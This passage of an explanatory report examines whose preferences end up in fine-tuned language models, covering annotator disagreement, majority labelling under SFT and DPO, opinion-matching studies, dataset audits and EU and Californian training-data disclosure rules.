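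The 90 per cent figure comes from a favourable test, because the researchers compared the models on prompts from the preference dataset itself. It shows that a model learns what the data reward in familiar situations. Side effects such as emergent misalignment appear in unfamiliar ones, where the same features may not predict behaviour as well.

### What still needs a trained model

Before training, a developer can compare datasets on a trait, find groups of examples that reward something unwanted, and decide which ones to read. The developer can also change what the model will learn from them. One method that Bhalla and colleagues tested subtracts a score for the unwanted trait from the reward:

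$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In tests with planted traits, such as overconfidence, the correction substantially reduced the trait. Removing individual tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable when it was spread throughout a response.

These methods need a model to extract the direction from, but it doesn't have to be the finished one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pre-training still steer a model after fine-tuning. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure failed for some traits, and that capturing them required a direction from a related model that had already been fine-tuned.

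None of these studies predicted a stance distribution on a political topic. A developer choosing between two SFT sets could build a direction from paired answers about the migrant centre and see which set pushes further along it. But the developer would have to fine-tune a model and ask it about the centre to learn how often it will support it. A small model may be enough for a first check, since 82 per cent of the Transluce datasets that changed a 1.7-billion-parameter model also changed one with 14 billion. However, the team looked only at datasets that had already affected the small model, so a trial on a small model could miss effects that appear only in larger ones.

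## Whose preferences end up in the model, and how could an outsider find out?

Someone who can predict how a dataset will affect a model may still not know whose views the data reflects. A model might favour the migrant centre because of a rule its developer wrote, the opinions of the people who compared its answers, or the tendencies of an older model that wrote its training examples. Researchers can compare a model's answers with opinion polls to see which groups they resemble, but this doesn't show where the answers came from. To learn that, an outsider has to know how the developer made the fine-tuning data, and most companies publish little about it.

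### Five ways for people to influence a model

Five groups influence the model's preferences: the people who write the rules, the annotators, the users whose conversations the developer collects, the makers of any teacher model or LLM judge, and whoever decides how much of each source goes into the final mix.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from 2022 that preceded ChatGPT, is an early documented case. OpenAI took prompts from its customers, up to 200 per user, and about 40 labellers then wrote or compared responses. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) reports that the company hired these labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI's researchers chose them with a screening test and decided what they should look for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training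 data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore prefer different answers to a dangerous request at different stages.

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If every comparison split them in the same proportion, about 84 per cent would be in the majority and 16 per cent in the minority, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness, but even a small, trained team seems to have had real differences of opinion. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reports an optional survey of its labellers, who came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

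A few people can also label a very large dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators made the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Each made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person's habits affect nearly 1 per cent of the labels.

Users influence which subjects the data cover. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans asked models about abortion more often than people from any other region did, and that older people asked about elections more often than younger people did. A developer who collects mostly American conversations will probably train the model on more questions about abortion. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train its models on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product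 Codex, unless users opt out.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. The annotators who worked on those older models may therefore influence the new one without having seen any of its training data.

Whoever sets the mix of fine-tuning data can shrink a group's influence without changing any labels. If 500 annotators write 10,000 answers and a teacher model writes 990,000, the annotators' answers make up 1 per cent of the data.

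### How much people disagree

To build PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They asked participants to discuss their own values in some conversations and controversial subjects in others. Up to four models responded to each opening message, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100.

Before the conversations, participants said what they wanted from a model. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it should share their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

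The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants ranked the top ten models quite differently.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the whole American sample less well than models chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white participants less well.

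No model in PRISM was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the American sample came first in 45 per cent of the opening comparisons in which it appeared. People also chose by length, formatting and tone, so those who preferred another model did not necessarily object to this one's values. PRISM's participants were all English speakers from a crowdwork platform, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the dataset may understate how much people disagree worldwide.

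Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement about values more directly, by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips. Most tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers to each: two that opposed each other, a balanced one, and a standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

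Preferences varied widely within all five countries, but the 21 models tested almost always gave secular and self-expressive answers in English. Only 41 per cent of the participants scored as high on both secular and self-expressive values as the lowest-scoring models. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

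The comparison makes people look somewhat more varied than they are, because each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices, while each model's score covers all the prompts. Even if people had no preferences and picked among the prepared answers at random, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This chance variation doesn't explain why all the models fall on the same side.

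### When the answers offer no real choice

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose four models all answer the question about the migrant centre by weighing costs and benefits, then suggesting ways to welcome newcomers. An annotator who opposes the centre can pick the least enthusiastic answer, but the dataset will not record their opposition.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. When they drew four answers from the same model, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time and at least one that stressed security 30 per cent of the time. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help. When they instead asked for all four answers at once and told the model that the answers should "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction did not name any values.

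To see how this affects training, they had GPT-4o label answers to the PRISM prompts according to one chosen value at a time. They used the labels to adapt two Llama models through example prompts, SFT, DPO or GRPO, and compared each adapted model with the original, using GPT-4o as the judge again. With independently drawn answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time with the deliberately varied answers.

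The experiment shows that preference data can't teach a value that the answers never express. It does not show how well a model would learn real people's preferences, because GPT-4o, unlike people, applied one value consistently. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries.

### How majority labels erase a minority

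Disagreement can also disappear when developers combine the labels. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A on every question and 40 per cent prefer answer B. A developer can ask one random person per question, take the majority vote of five random people, or take the majority vote of everyone. The table shows how often a model would give answer A under each method, if training reached its optimum.

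| Who decides each label | Labels for A (%) | Model after SFT: A (%) | Model after DPO: A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 60 | 60 | 98.3 |
| Majority of five | 68 | 68 | More than 99.9 |
| Majority of everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The DPO column assumes a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often. DPO amplifies a modest imbalance in the labels, so even a dataset that records all of the minority's choices can produce a model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

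Average satisfaction would not reveal a problem. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B. If the model always gives A, 60 per cent of people get the answer they prefer. If it gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, an average of 52 per cent do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who maximises average approval will therefore choose the model that ignores the minority.

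How unfair this is depends on whether the same people lose each time. If different people make up the 40 per cent on each question, everyone gets the answer they prefer about 60 per cent of the time, but if the same 40 per cent disagree on everything, they never get it. HH-RLHF can't be used to tell which is true, because it has one annotator per prompt and the published labels don't identify the annotators. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, and its labels can be linked across prompts.

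### Alternatives to a single majority

A developer could model groups separately, such as by training one reward model for people who favour the migrant centre and another for people who oppose it. The results with varied answers suggest that this is technically possible. But preferences varied widely within every country that Zhang and colleagues studied, so a single model for Brazilians would still have to favour some Brazilians' preferences over others'. A model for each person avoids this problem but needs more data than most people provide. PRISM has a median of six conversations per participant, and Community Alignment has 26. Personal models could also tell people only what they already believe, and they don't suit a town hall whose chatbot has to treat all residents alike.

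Developers can also ask the public about the rules instead of individual answers. Anthropic tried this in 2023 in a project named Collective Constitutional AI, and the Apertus developers surveyed Swiss residents about their charter. People can discuss a short list of rules, but not 100,000 comparisons. But people who agree on a general rule may disagree once they see how a model applies it. In PRISM, participants' stated preferences correlated only weakly with their ratings of actual conversations. Voting on rules instead of answers can also leave the same minority outvoted.

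Developers can also state which values they have chosen. Anthropic does this in its constitution for its Claude models, and Solaiman and Dennison did it in the positions they wrote for GPT-3. Readers can then object to a particular sentence and check whether the model follows it. But the developer still decides what to write, and other people have to interpret it. Anthropic notes that human trainers review Claude's responses during training, so their reading of the constitution matters too.

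The three approaches can work together, but a stated set of values is the easiest for outsiders to check, and it requires developers to defend their choice openly. A rule that the model must stay neutral on immigration is also a choice, and PRISM's low ratings for refusals to give an opinion suggest that some people will dislike it.

### Which groups a model's answers resemble

The best-known attempt to match models with groups of people is OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answer options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score is

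$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1-\frac{W(D_m(q),\,D_G(q))}{N-1}\right]$$

where $D_m(q)$ is the model's distribution over the $N$ options for question $q$, and $D_G(q)$ is the group's. $W$ measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Models that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback shifted towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of them, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99 per cent probability to approval of Joe Biden. Every model poorly represented the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's opinions.

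The score depends on how spread out a model's answers are, as well as on which options it picks. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent across four options. A model that always gives the group's most popular answer scores 0.67, while a model that picks at random scores 0.83. This may be why ada, a small and weak base model, scored about 0.8 with every political group and text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Part of the apparent harm from human feedback may therefore be a loss of variety in the model's answers.

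The difference between groups is harder to explain this way. The base model davinci matched very conservative and liberal Americans almost equally, at 0.772 and 0.774. For text-davinci-003, the scores fell to 0.661 and 0.721, so the match worsened for both groups, but more for conservatives.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that newer models still share a narrow range of values. However, Elle compared reward models with the same kind of poll data and found the closest match with less-educated Southerners, which does not fit the pattern in OpinionQA. Multiple-choice surveys also share the weaknesses of other value questionnaires, such as sensitivity to format. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and reordered options, but they regard OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers against optimising for it.

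### Classifying the values in a dataset

An auditor can classify the training data instead of questioning the finished model. For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues drew up seven categories of values from a review of philosophy and ethics journals. Five annotators sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF into these categories. The researchers then trained a small language model on the labelled examples and used it to classify all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The table shows the two most common categories and the rarest, as percentages of each dataset.

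| Category | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca with GPT-4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84 | 33.71 | 78.17 | 66.56 |
| Information seeking | 31.71 | 31.82 | 5.67 | 26.45 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The categories were fairly clear to the annotators, whose agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The classifier's accuracy was about 80 per cent, and people who checked 500 of its labels accepted 84 per cent. It was good at recognising justice and rights but much weaker on empathy and well-being. Its estimates for rare categories also need caution, because the annotators put 3.12 per cent of their HH-RLHF sample under justice and rights, nearly twice the classifier's figure for the full dataset.

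A more basic problem is that the categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. A question about which branch of the American military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge, and answers for and against the migrant centre could both count as justice.

The preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF have almost the same profile, but this does not show that the annotators were indifferent to values. The classifier's input includes the user's messages, which are the same for both responses, and is limited to 128 tokens per conversation. In longer conversations, the input may end before the two responses differ. *Value Imprint* therefore gives a rough picture of which subjects a dataset covers, but misses the differences that preference optimisation learns from. Movva and colleagues found such differences by comparing the two responses directly.

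By reading the examples, Obi and colleagues also found some offensive responses that annotators had marked as better, including one that mocked women in reply to a question about making society worse for them.

### The steps of an audit

No single test shows whose preferences a model carries, but an auditor can combine several.

| Step | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A list of sources, their shares, and the models that wrote or scored responses | Who could have influenced the data |
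| Annotators' instructions | Guidelines, screening tests, the annotators' backgrounds and their separate labels | What annotators had to judge and how much they disagreed |
| Value profile | The data, or a random sample | Which positions the data express and which ones the labels favour |
| Comparison of models | Saved copies of the model from each stage | At which stage the values changed |
| Attribution and retraining | The data, the training code, a starting model and computing time | Whether a source or group of examples caused the change |

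Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model favours the migrant centre. The provenance list shows that 2,000 of 100,000 SFT examples concern migration, and that one teacher model wrote the responses in 1,700 of them. The annotators who compared later responses were told to prefer the more "constructive" one. Both are possible causes of the model's preference, but the auditor hasn't yet shown that either is responsible.

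For the value profile, the auditor has a classifier find responses that oppose migration, separately among preferred and rejected responses. Because the classifier makes mistakes, its raw count needs correcting:

$$p = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

Here $o$ is the share it flags, $s$ is the share of opposing responses it catches, $f$ is the share of other responses it flags by mistake, and $p$ is the estimated true share. The auditor can estimate $s$ and $f$ by checking a few hundred labels by hand. If $s$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.02, a raw share $o$ of 5 per cent among preferred responses gives an estimated true share of 3.8 per cent, and 8 per cent among rejected ones gives 7.7 per cent. Annotators therefore rejected opposing responses about twice as often as they preferred them. A raw share of 2 per cent would not show that there were any opposing responses, since false alarms alone could produce it.

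Next, the auditor measures the stance distribution of each saved copy. If support is 0.40 in the base model, 0.62 after SFT and 0.63 after preference optimisation, the annotators' labels made little difference and the auditor should examine the SFT data more closely. The auditor can use influence estimates to choose which examples to test, but can confirm their effect only by retraining the model.

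The auditor then replaces the teacher's 1,700 responses with responses from another source and retrains the model several times. If support falls to 0.45, and replacing 1,700 randomly chosen responses instead leaves it at 0.61, the teacher's answers about migration caused most of the increase. The provenance list identifies the company that made the teacher. To find the people whose views the teacher had learned, the auditor would have to repeat the audit on that company's data.

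Someone who can only query a finished model can measure its stances and compare them with polls, but cannot carry out most of these steps. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed had this kind of access.

### What developers disclose

Olmo 3 comes closest to allowing a full audit, because its data, training recipes and intermediate models are public. Outsiders would find it harder to trace preferences that came from its teacher models, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, which other companies developed.

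The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes its training data in a few paragraphs. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other, unnamed models. It says the constitution is the target for fine-tuning. It also says that crowd workers from outside platforms choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It mentions fair pay and safe working conditions, but not how many workers took part, where they live or what instructions they received.

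OpenAI's statement for California, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is shorter still. It covers all of the company's systems together and mentions "human trainers and researchers" without further detail. The company's European summary for GPT-6 Astra has more on synthetic data. Besides the three GPT models, it refers to unnamed internal and third-party models that generate examples for purposes including safety. The only human contributors it mentions are vendors and "experienced professionals".

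| Information | Olmo 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 system card | GPT-6 Astra, EU summary | OpenAI, California statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning datasets | Published | General categories | General categories | General categories |
| Shares of each source | Published | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Teacher models | Named | Not named | Three named, others not | Not named |
| Annotators' numbers and countries | Varies by dataset | Not given | Not given | Not given |
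| Copies from each stage | Published | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |

### The European and Californian rules

Two laws now require companies to publish summaries of their training data, and both cover fine-tuning. In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a summary for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Providers must say whether they used conversations with users, name any commercially available models that generated synthetic data, and describe data from human labellers.

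The template still leaves out most of what an audit of values needs. Providers do not have to give the exact mix of sources or explain how they select data, because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. The template also has no field for annotators' instructions or backgrounds. Providers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Olmo 3's SFT set has 2.27 million examples, and even if each were 10,000 tokens long, the total would be only about 23 billion. A large provider can therefore train on well-known public fine-tuning sets and describe them only in general terms. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model is likely to have to name more of its fine-tuning sets, because its summary covers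 only the data used for the modification.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies were slow to publish the required training-data summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab has since found 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* cites a press report that the EU's AI Office is checking compliance.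 The lab scores the summaries for transparency and usefulness, so a good score would not mean that a reader could tell which values a model would learn from the data.

California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Developers must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and the use of synthetic data. None of the twelve specifically concerns annotators' instructions or political balance. The law also doesn't specify how much detail is enough. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their statements on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make brief summaries the norm.

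Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources would help competitors. The state responds that the summaries are factual product information that can help people assess where a system's biases come from. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a district judge refused to suspend the law in March and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November that court had not published a decision, and the law remained in effect.

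Competition is a weaker reason to withhold information about annotators than to withhold lists of data sources. Developers could publish their instructions to annotators, the number of annotators in each country and how often annotators disagreed, without releasing any training examples. For the later steps, they could give independent auditors confidential access to the data and to saved copies of the model.
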